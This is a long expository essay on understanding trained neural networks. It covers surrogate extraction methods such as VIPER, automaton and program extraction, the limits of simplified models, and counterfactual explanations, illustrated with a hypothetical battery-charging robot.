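In neuroscience, models that reproduce the behaviour of neurons more accurately have sometimes been harder to understand. *Prediction Versus Understanding in Computationally Enhanced Neuroscience* (Chirimuuta, 2020) describes devices that record neurons in the motor cortex, a part of the brain that controls movement, and use the signals to move a robotic arm. To do this, a program must work out which movement the person intends. In a method from 1986, each neuron has a preferred direction, and the program adds up these directions, giving more weight to neurons that fire more. If a neuron that prefers "down" fires strongly and one that prefers "left" fires moderately, the arm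 should move down and slightly to the left. The method wrongly assumes that the preferred directions are spread evenly, but researchers used it successfully for nearly three decades.

Researchers later trained neural networks to do the same job, and monkeys using them in experiments reached their targets faster. When Chirimuuta wrote, the networks had not yet been proven in trials with people. The researchers didn't build an account of how neurons represent movement into these networks, and they couldn't extract one from the trained networks.

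Older models of vision assumed that a cell adds the light falling on some parts of its field of view and subtracts the light falling on others. These models predicted cells' responses to dots and bars but not to natural scenes. A neural network trained on cells' responses to random flicker, like the snow on an untuned television, predicted their responses to natural scenes fairly well.

Chirimuuta applies de Regt's test of whether scientists can see a model's typical consequences without exact calculation. They can with the older models, where more light in the right place means a stronger response, but not with the neural networks. Better tools might help, but she expects the networks to remain less intelligible than the older models. Even if somebody wrote out the function a network computes, it would have so many interacting terms that nobody could tell by looking at it what changing one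 would do.

The older models may not provide more understanding of the brain, since they are false and fail outside the laboratory. Chirimuuta, like Elgin, thinks false models can still give understanding. Someone who disagrees could say that the older models only help us understand how cells respond to dots and bars. Either way, the networks reproduce the cells' responses better, but the people who trained them can't say what the cells compute or why. Some neuroscientists have suggested redefining understanding as the ability to predict and control. This would almost make reproduction sufficient for understanding by definition, but it wouldn't explain what the cells compute or why.

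The people who train such networks know their layout and learning rule, but not what function the trained network computes. Some researchers think the layout and learning rule are the things worth understanding.

### Understanding the recipe instead

Lillicrap and Kording think people understand the recipe for a network better than the trained network because the recipe is compact. The code for a network that recognises objects takes fewer than 100 lines, while the trained network has millions of weights. They think people have so far understood only things they can describe compactly. Tic-tac-toe has its three rules, but people have long tried to write similar rules for Go in instruction books, without much success. Even a rule that eliminated half of all possible Go games would be almost useless, because it would take more than 5,300 such halvings to get from their estimate of 10^1600 games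 down to one.

They think this is because the world is complicated. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that a famous song is about red ones. Nobody could work these facts out from general principles. A network that recognises objects has absorbed a huge number of similar details from its training data, so any short description of it has to leave most of them out.

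The recipe for training a model is short because it leaves out the weights. It consists mainly of the architecture (how the network's parts are arranged), the objective (what counts as a good output) and the learning rule (how the weights change in response to errors). The recipe is also more useful than the weights to someone who wants to build something new, because they can adapt it to other tasks.

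Temperature and pressure summarise a gas well even though physicists can't track every atom, and there might be a similar summary of a brain or a trained network. Lillicrap and Kording doubt that such a summary could perform a complicated task as well as the original, though they don't rule out a useful approximate one. They argue that the atoms in a gas are interchangeable and soon lose the effects of past events, whereas each cell in a brain may be unique and may still carry the effects of events from early in life.

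The recipe can explain why a certain kind of ability arises. Suppose the robot's designers rewarded it for finishing jobs and penalised it for running out of power. That would explain why it learned to return to the charger earlier when it is further away. But the recipe isn't enough to predict whether the robot will charge at b = 5 and d = 6, because a slightly more cautious or reckless policy might have earned nearly the same reward. It also doesn't explain why the robot charges when its battery is already full.

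The recipe also can't explain why one training run turns out differently from another. Hinton and colleagues trained ten speech-recognition models with the same design, data and procedure, changing only the random values that the weights started from. Averaging the models' predictions raised the share of short sound segments they classified correctly from 58.9 to 61.1 per cent. Averaging identical models would have made no difference, so the ten must have made different mistakes. Someone could add the starting values to the recipe, which would in principle determine what each model does, but to find out she would have to repeat the whole training process, and she would end up with a copy of the network she already had.

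Ierusalem and Senin (2019), in *What Does It Mean to Understand?*, object that understanding a network's code isn't the same as understanding the network, just as understanding physics isn't the same as understanding the brain. They imagine a network with 1,000 weights and 10,000 lines of training code. People would still understand the code better than the weights, even though the code is longer. They think the real difference is that programmers can always trace the effects of a mistake in ordinary code, but often can't trace the effects of a mistake in a network's architecture.

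People can understand a 10,000-line program, which is a good objection to the idea that understanding requires compactness, though Lillicrap and Kording could reply that people understand it only because it divides into compact parts. The standard Ierusalem and Senin propose instead is harder to accept, because hardly anyone understands even a bicycle that well. They want a description at every possible level that leaves nothing unexpected and that no new fact contradicts. They also offer a simpler test, under which we understand neural networks if we can hear that the best model for a task has 100 layers and answer that 101 would be better.

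### What theories of training explain

Passing that test would require a theory that predicts the results of training from the recipe. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) argues that such a theory is beginning to emerge and proposes calling it "learning mechanics".

The learning rate, η, controls how far the weights move at each step of training. Suppose the error is shaped like a bowl with curvature λ. Each step then multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηλ. With η = 0.1 and a curvature of 15, this factor is −0.5, so each step overshoots the bottom but ends closer to it. With a curvature of 25, the factor is −1.5, and each step ends further away. The boundary is a curvature of 2/η, which is 20 here. When researchers train real networks on all their data at once, the largest curvature typically rises to about 2/η and then stays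 there. Theorists can now explain fairly well why it stops rising, but not why it rises.

Other, more practical results let engineers partly predict what a change to a network's design will do. A network's average error on new data falls along a predictable curve as they increase its size, training data and computing power. They can also find a good learning rate for a narrow network and use it for a much wider one, if they scale the wider network's other settings correctly.

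These results support the view that training is a good place to look for simple laws, but they also suggest that Lillicrap and Kording overestimated how well people understand the training recipe. People can evidently read every line of the training code without knowing why it works. Simon and colleagues say that engineers still train networks with methods they found largely by trial and error. No theory can yet reliably predict how steeply the error will fall as a network grows, or explain why some learning rules work much better than others.

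The theory also explains little about individual decisions because it mostly describes averages over many weights and inputs. Simon and colleagues consider it nearly hopeless to track individual weights in practical systems. They compare learning mechanics to physics, and the study of a network's internal mechanisms to biology. They expect learning mechanics alone to be too low-level to answer questions about meaning, such as what a part of a network represents.

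Different runs may have more in common than the ten speech models suggest. Networks that start from different random values often develop similar internal representations, and some image generators with different designs turn the same random noise into almost identical pictures. If this were true in general, people could learn a lot about one network by studying another. But how similar networks are depends on how researchers measure it, and Simon and colleagues list the question as an open problem. Even if networks are generally alike in the ways that matter, an accident like the robot's habit of charging when its battery is full could still vary from run to run.

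### When there is no shortcut

The physicist Stephen Wolfram argues that the only way to find out what some systems will do is to run them. He calls these systems computationally irreducible, meaning that no method can reach the result in substantially fewer steps than the system takes. His best-known example is Rule 30, which starts with one black cell in a long row of white ones and produces a new row at each step. If a cell's left neighbour is white, the cell will be black in the next row when it or its right neighbour (or both) is black. If its left neighbour is black, the cell will be black in the next row only when it and its right neighbour are both white. The middle cell goes black, black, white, black, and continues in a way that looks random. Wolfram conjectures that there is no quick way to work out its colour after a million steps.

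Irreducibility is a different obstacle from the one Lillicrap and Kording describe. Rule 30 has a very short description, but there is apparently no faster way to find its later states than to run it step by step. Lillicrap and Kording's obstacle arises with a Go network, which may have no short description even though it can evaluate a position in a fixed number of steps.

It isn't clear how far learned policies are irreducible. The small Atari students matched their teachers' scores, which suggests that a policy network can do a lot of unnecessary computation, but they may not have matched every move. Long sequences of decisions may be harder to shorten. The robot makes each decision with a simple comparison, but in a busy building its position after 1,000 decisions might depend on all of them, and going through them in order might be the quickest way to find it. Training could also be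 irreducible, in which case nobody could know exactly which quirks a run would produce without completing it.

If a policy's behaviour were irreducible, nobody could simulate all of it, since working through the steps by hand would just be a slow way of running it. So if understanding required being able to simulate everything a system does, nobody could understand the behaviour of the cellular automaton Rule 30. This requirement seems too strict, because someone who knows the rule can explain why any particular cell is black by pointing to three cells in the row above, and can rebuild the whole system from one sentence.

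She can also know things about rows that nobody has computed. For example, the pattern grows by one cell on the left at each step, and the new cell is always black because that cell was white in the row above, with a white cell on its left and a black one on its right. Irreducibility rules out a shortcut to every detail, but it still allows general facts like this one and rough predictions. Simon and colleagues give the example of fluid flowing through a pipe. An engineer can predict whether the flow will be turbulent from the pipe's diameter and the fluid's speed, density and viscosity, even though working out the fluid's path is extremely difficult. Similarly, she might be able to show that the robot will never run out of power even if she doesn't know where it will be at noon.

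## Extracting rules, trees and programs from a learned policy

General facts of this kind are easier to find in a page of rules than in a network's weights, so researchers have tried to convert trained policies into forms that people can read. Most of their methods distil the policy into a decision tree, a program or a set of rules instead of another network. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) covers more than 250 papers on agents that learn by trial and error from rewards. Of these, 34 build a readable surrogate for an agent's policy, and half of those use decision trees.

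A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, each usually comparing one number with a fixed threshold. "Charge when b ≤ 4" is a tree with three nodes, one for the question and one for each answer. An accurate tree would satisfy the reproduction requirement, since anyone could work through it by hand, but it isn't obvious what counts as accurate.

### Ninety-nine states out of a hundred

"Charge when b ≤ d" matches the robot's policy in 99 of its 100 states. The remaining state matters a lot if each job uses two units of battery and takes the robot one step further from its charger. To charge, the robot drives back, using one unit per step, and fills its battery. Every charge therefore leaves it at b = 9 and d = 0, the one state that the rule gets wrong. The network's policy there is to charge again, which changes nothing, so the robot keeps charging forever.

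A robot running the network from b = 7 and d = 1 does two jobs, returns to the charger when b = 3 and d = 3, and never works again. A robot following the rule from the same start makes the same first three decisions, but then goes back to work and does 750 jobs in its first 1,000 decisions. The rule's fidelity is 99 per cent if every state counts once, 75 per cent over the 1,000 states that the robot following the rule visits, and 0.3 per cent over the 1,000 that the robot running the network visits. Someone who saw only the first figure would wrongly expect the rule to predict almost everything the robot running the network does.

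In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) prove that counting how often a surrogate agrees with the policy can favour a worse surrogate. In a small version of their example, a player starts in the middle of a corridor of 19 squares. The policy walks eight squares to the left and then steps down to a prize worth 30. One surrogate always walks left. It agrees with the policy in nine of the ten squares it visits, but it never steps down, so it wins nothing. Another surrogate always walks right and agrees with the policy only in the last square, where it finds a prize worth 29.5.

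### How VIPER extracts a tree

Bastani and colleagues designed their method, VIPER, to avoid this problem. It needs a trained network and an estimate of how much reward each action will lead to. It then works in rounds:

1. The network plays several games, and VIPER records each state and the action the network chose.
2. VIPER draws a sample from these records, picking a state more often if a wrong action there would be costly.
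3. It fits a decision tree to the sample.
4. The tree plays several games. For each state the tree reaches, VIPER records what the network would have done there, adds this to the collection and goes back to step 2.

After a fixed number of rounds, VIPER keeps the tree that performs best.

Step 4 matters because a tree makes mistakes, and its mistakes take it to places where the network would never go. Records of the network's own games contain no advice about those places. An older method called DAGGER also includes this step, but it treats all disagreements as equally bad. VIPER weights each state by

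w(s) = V(s) − min_a Q(s, a)

Here Q(s, a) is the expected total reward for taking action a in state s and then following the network's policy, and V(s) is the expected total if the network also chooses the first action. The weight is how much expected reward the worst available action would lose compared with the network's choice.

Suppose the robot earns 1 for each job and loses 10 if it runs out of power on the way home. At b = 3 and d = 3, the network sends the robot to charge, and the robot earns nothing more. If the robot did another job instead, it would earn 1 and then get stranded, for a total of −9, so the weight is 9. The weights at b = 7 and b = 5 on the same trip are 2 and 1, because charging too early means missing only a job or two. VIPER therefore gives the most weight to the decision to turn back.

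At b = 9 and d = 0 the weight is zero because the network's choice, charging, is already the worst action available, so no surrogate could do worse. VIPER drops this state from its sample, and a tree with the single test b ≤ 4 fits the rest of the sample. This tree agrees with the network in only 74 of the 100 states. A robot following the tree does 750 jobs in 1,000 decisions, and nothing in the tree shows that the network's robot is stuck at its charger. In practice the values often come from the network's own estimates, which may contain the same mistake as its policy, and then VIPER might preserve that mistake.

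Bastani and colleagues wanted a policy that performs well and that they could check mathematically, so this isn't a defect in VIPER. But a method designed to find a good policy will tend to leave out a network's faults, and people often want an explanation because they are worried about faults.

### What VIPER's trees can do

Bastani and colleagues report how much reward their trees earned, but not how often tree and network chose the same action. In the Atari game Pong, the network won every point, scoring the maximum of 21. After 80 rounds of ten games each, VIPER produced a tree with 769 nodes that also scored 21. DAGGER needed 7,967 nodes to do as well. A tree with three nodes earned a perfect score at keeping a pole upright on a moving cart. Controlling a simulated running robot was harder. The tree for that task had 9,757 nodes and earned 4,014, compared with 4,189 for the network.

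The Pong network takes screen images as input, while the tree takes seven numbers that the researchers extracted from those images, such as the ball's position and velocity. We may learn something from the tree about how the network plays once it has located the ball, but we can't learn how it finds the ball, which is probably a large part of what the network computes.

A surrogate can be misleading even when its score is perfect. Bastani and colleagues tested a network and a 31-node tree on a simplified version of Pong, in which the player tries to keep a ball in the air for as long as possible. Both achieved the maximum score in 50 test games. Using a program that searches for logical contradictions, the researchers then found that the tree could lose. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the tree makes the paddle swing back and forth, and the paddle may miss. The network did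 not fail in that situation. The researchers repaired the tree by adding one question at the top and proved that the repaired tree never loses.

Someone who studied the first tree to understand the network would have found a weakness that the network didn't have. The proof likewise applies only to the repaired tree, not to the network. Bastani and colleagues say they have no way of knowing whether the network has weaknesses of its own.

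### Automata and programs

TREPAN, which Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik published in the 1990s, extracts decision trees from networks that classify inputs rather than choose actions. It queries the network on real examples and, where those are scarce, on artificial ones it generates. At each step it splits the node with the largest expected gain in fidelity to the network. A split can test whether, for example, at least three of five conditions are true, which keeps the tree smaller. TREPAN is designed to match the network, including its faults, but it doesn't account for where a sequence of decisions would lead.

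A recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and updates its internal numbers after each symbol. A natural surrogate for it is an automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states and a table that gives the next state for each state and symbol. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) uses a 1987 procedure that learns an automaton from the answers to two kinds of question. The first is whether the network accepts a particular sequence, which is easy to answer by running the network. The second is whether a proposed automaton matches the network on every sequence and, if not, where it fails.

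Nobody can check every sequence, so Weiss and colleagues approximate the answer. They build a second, rough automaton by grouping similar internal states of the network, and look for a sequence on which it disagrees with the proposed automaton. They then run the network on that sequence. If the proposed automaton is wrong, the sequence is a counterexample, and the procedure uses it to revise the proposal. If the rough automaton is wrong, they split one of its groups and try again. Even when the two automata agree completely, the network may differ from both.

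This works well if the network has learned something simple. For networks that had learned randomly generated languages with 10 states, the extracted automata usually had 10 or 11 states and agreed with the networks more than 99 per cent of the time, including on sequences of 1,000 symbols. Another network had learned to recognise balanced brackets. With each counterexample, the extracted automaton could handle brackets nested one level deeper, up to eight levels. The search also found an unbalanced sequence that the network wrongly accepted, even though it had made no mistakes on about 44,600 training examples.

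Extraction failed in a more informative way on a network trained to recognise simple email addresses. The network classified all 40,000 training examples and all 2,000 test examples correctly, but within seconds the method found strings without an @ sign that the network accepted. The automaton grew to 134 states, and its accuracy on the training examples was still close to random guessing. Weiss and colleagues suspect that the network had learned something too complicated for any small automaton to represent. They came to suspect this by trying and failing to reproduce a network that had looked perfect. *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (2024) applies the approach to transformers, the networks behind today's language models, and notes that checking whether an automaton fully matches a network remains intractable in general.

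Programs can express more than trees or automata, because they can do arithmetic and remember earlier observations. *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Murali and colleagues, 2018) extracted programs from a network that drives a simulated racing car. A person first writes a sketch, which gives the program's general form and leaves the numbers and conditions blank. A search then looks for the program of that form that best imitates the network. As in VIPER, the program sometimes drives the car itself, and the network supplies the right action wherever the program ends up. Without that step, or without the sketch, the search never found a program that could finish a lap.

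The program for the accelerator uses two of the car's 29 sensors. It sets a target engine speed of 0.44, on a scale from 0 to 1, if the car is almost exactly in the middle of the track, and 0.40 otherwise. It then sets the accelerator based on how far the engine speed is below the target, how far below it has been recently and how fast it is changing. On the easier of two tracks, the extracted programs averaged a reward of 115.32 per step, compared with 118.39 for the network. On the harder track, the programs took 2 minutes 39 seconds per lap, compared with 1 minute 50 seconds for the network. *Programmatic Policy Extraction by Iterative Local Search* (2022) similarly found simple programs for swinging up a pendulum that performed almost as well as the policy they imitated.

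Verma and colleagues then tried both drivers on four tracks that neither had seen. The programs finished all four, while the networks crashed on each one after between 1.6 and 3.2 kilometres. The programs also steered much more smoothly. These results favour the programs as safe drivers but count against them as explanations of the networks, because an engineer who had studied only the program would have predicted that the network could handle the new tracks.

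### Learning logical rules from an agent's actions

More recent work has tried to measure how much of an agent's behaviour a set of rules captures. Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, start from recordings of what an agent did in each state. They translate these into a hand-chosen vocabulary, with terms such as "good shelf to the north at distance 1". A program then searches for the shortest set of if-then rules that accounts for the examples.

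One of their tasks involves two robots that fetch shelves in a simulated warehouse. The method learned ten rules for one robot. Under one of them, the robot moves forward if it is carrying nothing and a shelf ready for delivery is no more than one cell to the north. Each rule makes sense, but together the rules accounted for only about 8 per cent of the robots' actions at the start of training and almost 30 per cent at the end. The measure is also generous, because it counts an action as covered if the rules recommend it, even if they also recommend a different one.

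The average combines very different results for different actions. The rules for picking up a shelf were much more reliable than the rules for moving around, probably because there are many equivalent ways to reach a place (a robot can turn right by turning left three times) but only one way to lift a shelf. When Veronese and colleagues applied the same rules to robots in larger warehouses, coverage generally fell, though it stayed fairly high for picking up shelves. So these rules might let someone predict when a robot will lift a shelf, but not the route it will take to get there.

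Veronese and colleagues also compared the rules of different agents in a game where two defenders keep an opponent away from a target. The two defenders had the same goal, but their rules gave different actions for the same situation almost as often as a defender's rules and the opponent's rules did. They think the defenders had divided up the work, each guarding a different place. The reward alone would not have revealed this, which suggests that even rules with low coverage can point to something worth investigating.

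The results so far vary widely in size and quality:

| What researchers extracted | Size | How well it did |
|---|---|---|
| Tree for balancing a pole | 3 nodes | Same reward as the network (200) |
| Tree for Pong | 769 nodes | Same reward as the network (21) |
| Tree for a simulated runner | 9,757 nodes | Reward of 4,014, against 4,189 |
| Automata for ten-state languages | Usually 10 or 11 states | Over 99 per cent agreement |
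| Automaton for email addresses | 134 states | Close to random |
| Programs for driving, easier track | Accelerator: one condition, two formulas | Reward of 115.32, against 118.39 |
| Rules for a warehouse robot | 10 rules | Almost 30 per cent of actions |

### Trees that are too large to follow

Nobody can keep 769 nodes in mind. Rudin cites the psychological finding that people can handle seven items at once, give or take two. But finding a single action in a tree is much easier than taking in the whole tree. Bastani and colleagues limited their Pong trees to a depth of 16, so a person could find the tree's action in any state by answering at most 16 questions. She could do this correctly every time without noticing any strategy in the tree's 385 possible endpoints. Her position would be much like that of someone who looks up the robot's actions in the 100-row table. If being able to simulate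 a policy were enough to understand it, both of them would understand the policies they were using.

A large tree is weak evidence that a policy is complicated, because some of its size can come from the tree format or the extraction method. A tree that compares one number at a time with a fixed threshold can't test whether b ≤ d directly. It has to test whether b is 0, then whether d is 0, then whether b is 1, and so on, and it needs 37 nodes to get every case right. A program can make the same comparison in one line. The extraction method can also add unnecessary nodes. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) shows that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best possible trade-off between size and performance.

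Cutting a tree down to a readable size can make it perform much worse. VIPER's Pong tree scored a nearly perfect 20 with 127 nodes but 0 with 31 nodes, meaning that it lost as many points as it won. A reader who chooses the smaller tree because she can understand it is therefore studying a much weaker player. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) points out that the extracted policy performs badly if no tree approximates the network well.

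### Surrogates that fail on unfamiliar data

Simplifying a network's internal representations can also produce a model that differs from the original on new inputs, as the driving programs did on new tracks. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained small transformers to close brackets of 20 types, nested up to ten deep. To choose the right closing bracket, a model has to find the most recent bracket that is still open. It does this by comparing lists of numbers that represent positions in the sequence. Friedman and colleagues compressed these lists to a few dimensions, as researchers often do to make them readable, and put the compressed versions back into the model.

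With only four dimensions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on bracket patterns like those in the training data. On patterns missing from that data, the original was almost always right, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. Another simplified version, which used only the position the original weighted most heavily, was slightly better than the original at brackets nested more deeply than in training, so a researcher relying on it would have overestimated the original. Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps between original and simplified versions of larger code-completion models on programming languages absent from the training data.

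*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) helps to explain why, by showing that the directions in which a network's activations vary most can leave out information the network needs. In one demonstration, a small network computed an easy property of its input and a hard one. When the researchers kept only the two directions of greatest variation, the network still identified the easy property perfectly but did no better than chance on the hard one. It needed at least four directions to do better.

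The robot's two-unit network is an extreme case of this problem. Its first unit ranges from −9 to 9, while its second is 0 in 99 states and 1 in the remaining state. Any method that keeps whatever varies most will discard the second unit, even though that unit is the reason the robot never goes back to work.

Fidelity on familiar data therefore shows only that a surrogate works on similar data. This is a serious limitation for policies, because their actions determine which situations come next, and because people usually want to know what a policy will do in untested situations.

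### Must a simpler explanation be wrong?

Rudin thinks problems like these are unavoidable, because only the model itself is completely faithful to what it computes, and people who use any other explanation can't be sure where it is wrong. She concludes that in high-stakes decisions people should stop explaining opaque models and use models that are readable to begin with.

Rudin's argument does not rule out an exact explanation that is simpler than the network it explains. The rule "Charge when b ≤ d, or when b = 9 and d = 0" is far shorter than the hundred-unit version of the robot's network and reproduces everything it does. Rudin can accept this, since she would say that the original policy was simple all along and that its owner should replace the network with the rule.

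Users can detect some failures of an explanation, despite Rudin's claim that they can't tell where it fails. A judge who has both a model's decision and a surrogate can check whether the two agree in the case before her, and she knows not to rely on the surrogate if they differ. But agreement doesn't show her whether the surrogate used the same reasons as the model or will match it in future cases. Rudin's worry therefore applies more strongly to predictions, and to explanations of how a model works, than to the agreement rate alone.

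Rudin also has evidence that readable models can be as accurate as more complex ones. A model with three rules, based only on age and number of past crimes, predicts rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, which requires more than 130 pieces of information. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the accuracy of different algorithms varied by at most one percentage point, and the researchers gained more from being able to read a model's results and correct the data than from changing the algorithm. Both examples use tables of meaningful facts, though, and Rudin agrees that deep learning has a large advantage with images. The gap between program and network on the harder racing track suggests that replacing a policy with a program can also reduce performance.

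*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) describes Rudin's position as one of two dominant approaches to opaque models in science. The other is to explain a complex model after training it, and philosophers who favour this approach have questioned whether an explanation that is wrong in places is a bad one. In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, Fleisher (2022) responds to the objection that surrogates are rationalisations, which fit a model's decisions without giving the real reasons for them. He argues that surrogates can work like idealisations in science, where a false assumption may help people see what matters. On his view, someone can understand a model adequately through a surrogate that doesn't always match the model's outputs and doesn't compute them in a similar way.

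Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, also starts from the fact that science makes productive use of deliberate distortions, so an explanation shouldn't be rejected just because it is partly false. She proposes testing whether an explanation method's distortions belong to a successful idealisation or are deceptive. The answer plausibly depends on what the user wants to know. For example, the rule "charge when b ≤ d" explains why the robot turned back at b = 3 and d = 3, but not why it hasn't done any work since Tuesday.

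The robot supports, up to a point, Fleisher's claim that a surrogate need not work in a similar way to the model it imitates. "Charge when b ≤ d" doesn't describe how the hundred-unit network works, since nothing in it compares battery with distance. Yet someone who knows the rule can say correctly, in nearly every case, how the robot's action would change if its battery were lower or its charger closer. Rudin's example of a surrogate that uses race to imitate a model based on age and criminal history fails this test. It might match the model's predictions just as often, but it falsely implies that changing only a person's race would change the prediction. Both surrogates work differently from the originals, but only the robot's gives its user a mostly correct idea of what the answers depend on.

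## Counterfactual explanations and feature attributions

An explainer can find out what a model's answer depends on by trying changed inputs on the model itself, without building a surrogate. A counterfactual explanation of a single decision describes a small change to the input that would have changed the output. For example, a bank might tell an applicant that it refused her a loan because she earns £30,000 a year, and that it would have lent her the money if she earned £45,000.

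Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed giving counterfactual explanations to people affected by automated decisions. An applicant refused by a bank may want to understand why, contest the refusal, or find out what to change before she applies again. They argue she can do all three without knowing how the model works. The explanation includes only facts about her, so she doesn't have to follow the model's arithmetic, and the bank doesn't have to publish it. This is close to Woodward's view that explanations answer what-if questions, except that the applicant gets the answer to only one of them.

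### Finding the nearest input with a different output

Wachter and colleagues treat the search for a counterfactual as an optimisation problem. Let x be the original input, f(x) the model's output, and y′ the output the person would have preferred. The search looks for a new input x′ that solves

min over x′, max over λ: λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term is large when the new output is far from y′, and the second, d, measures how far the new input is from the original. The search finds the best x′ for one value of λ, then increases λ to penalise missing the target more heavily, repeating until the output is close enough to y′. The algorithms that adjust a network's weights during training can also do this search, by holding the weights fixed and adjusting the input. The bank has to run the model many times during the search, but the applicant never has to run it.

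At b = 3 and d = 5, the robot charges. It would have carried on working if its battery level had been 6, or if the charger had been only two steps away. Suppose we tell its owner only about the battery level of 6. If she also knows that no smaller change would have worked, she can infer that the robot charges in all 13 states that differ from this one by less than three units in total, counting this state itself. She also knows from the explanation that it carries on working at b = 6 and d = 5, so she knows what it does in 14 of the 100 states.

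She doesn't know whether distance matters, because a robot that ignored distance and charged whenever b ≤ 5 would have produced the same explanation. If she hears that the robot would also have kept working at d = 2, she can rule this out, but she still doesn't know what it would do at b = 8 and d = 4 unless she guesses that it compares b with d.

She also learns nothing about the quirk, though she might by asking about a different state. The robot works at b = 8 and d = 1, and the nearest state in which it charges is b = 9 and d = 0. The quirk is the nearest counterfactual for 14 of the 44 states in which the robot works. If she asks about the robot that has been sitting at its charger since Tuesday, the explanation will be that it would go back to work if somebody moved the charger one step away. This tells her what is keeping the robot there, but not why it has the quirk.

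A counterfactual explanation can leave a feature unchanged even when the model's predictions depend on it. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network, with 941 weights, to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam score and race. For each of five students, they searched for the nearest input for which the network predicted an average grade. For the two black students, the search raised the exam score and changed their race to white, which shows that the network's predictions depended on race. For the three white students, it changed only the exam score. Anyone who saw only those three explanations could easily conclude that the network ignored race.

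### Mapping where a policy changes its action

Researchers have used counterfactuals less for policies than for classifiers, and Saulières notes that they are under-represented in work on explaining agents. One recent method answers the question for a policy exactly, provided that its states are discrete and it always takes the same action in the same state. Elashkin and Grumberg (2025), in *STACHE*, start from one state and compute two things:

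- The robustness region contains every state that one can reach by changing one feature at a time, by the smallest possible amount, without the policy's action ever changing on the way.
- The minimal counterfactuals are the nearest states in which the policy does something else.

The algorithm first checks the states one unit from the start, then their neighbours, and so on. When it reaches a state with a different action, it records that state and doesn't search beyond it. It can't miss a minimal counterfactual, because every earlier state on a shortest path to one is closer to the start and must therefore have the original action. It also runs the policy on every state it reports, so every counterfactual it reports is correct, whereas a surrogate might get some wrong.

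From b = 3 and d = 5, the robot's robustness region is all 55 states where b ≤ d. Its edge is the nine states where b is one more than d, and the search stops there. Four of these nine, including the two already mentioned, are minimal counterfactuals. The search never reaches the quirk, because the robot works in every state next to the quirk. A search from any of the working states would find the quirk on the edge of the region. A search from the quirk would give a region containing only that state, which should make an inspector suspicious.

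Elashkin and Grumberg tested the method on networks that drive a simulated taxi around a small grid. In one state, the taxi is in the same place as its passenger and should pick him up. An untrained network drove north into a wall instead, and its region contained nine apparently unrelated states. A fully trained network picked up the passenger, and its region contained three states, which differed only in the passenger's destination. Moving either the taxi or the passenger changed the action. So in that situation the trained network's action evidently depended on the taxi and the passenger being in the same place, as it should, and not on the destination.

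In another state the taxi has to drive south to reach the passenger. A half-trained network went north, and any small change altered its action, so its region contained only the starting state. The fully trained network went south, and its region contained 125 states. A small region can therefore mean either that a policy is as precise as it should be or that it is erratic, and the user has to know enough about the task to tell which. These examples come from a handful of states in simple environments. Large regions take a long time to search, so Elashkin and Grumberg also offer a version that stops once it has found the minimal counterfactuals.

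The regions also depend on how the user describes a state. A list of coordinates gives meaningful neighbours, but changing one pixel of a screen image usually doesn't correspond to any change in the game. The method also doesn't check whether the states in a region could ever occur.

### Which change is the smallest?

One decision usually has many counterfactuals. Which is nearest depends on how the explainer measures the change, and nothing about the robot makes one measure correct. If we add up the changes in battery and distance, four states tie for nearest to b = 3 and d = 5, each with a total change of three. If we square the changes before adding them, b = 4 and d = 3 ties with b = 5 and d = 4, and both are nearer than any state that changes only the battery or only the distance. If we add the changes without squaring but count a unit of battery half as much as a step of distance, the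 nearest is b = 6 with the distance unchanged.

A bad choice of distance measure can produce absurd advice. When Wachter and colleagues squared the raw changes for their law students, the search tended to change earlier grades, which vary over a much smaller range than exam scores. One student with a grade average of 3.7 got a counterfactual with an average of −1.6, and another got one of 8.4. The researchers recommend dividing each change by how much that feature typically varies in the data, then adding up the results. With this measure, the search changed the students' exam scores instead of their grades. It also tends to change few features, which makes the explanations easier to read.

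Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, object that scaling by the data is still arbitrary from the applicant's point of view. One lender's data might make a year in the same job equivalent to $5,000 of income, and another's to $10,000. The two lenders could then give the same person different advice, and neither figure reflects how hard the changes would be for her.

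With images, the nearest input that changes the answer may not be a meaningful image. Alterations that people can barely see, called adversarial perturbations, can make a classifier label a photograph as something completely different. Wachter and colleagues point out that these perturbations are essentially counterfactuals. They conclude that a counterfactual should be a possible input as well as a close one, and that researchers can't yet characterise possible images well enough to use counterfactual explanations reliably on images.

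Many methods also omit whole classes of counterfactual explanation. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) distinguishes explanations of a single decision from explanations of a whole model, and reasons sufficient for an outcome from reasons necessary for it. It finds that nearly all existing methods produce the same type of sufficient reason for a single decision.

### Changes that nobody can make

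Barocas and colleagues also object that people can't simply change one feature and hold the rest constant. Suppose a lender considers income and time in the current job, and advises an applicant to earn $5,000 more. If she moves to a better-paid job, her time in the job drops to zero and the lender may refuse her again. If she waits for a raise, she also gains time in the job and might qualify with a smaller increase. The explanation may not mention time in the job, so she has no way of knowing that changing employers is risky.

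The robot has the same problem if each step it drives uses one unit of battery. At b = 3 and d = 5, it would work rather than charge if it were three steps closer to the charger. But driving those three steps would empty its battery and leave it two steps from the charger, where its policy is still to charge. The counterfactual is true, but someone would have to move the charger to bring it about.

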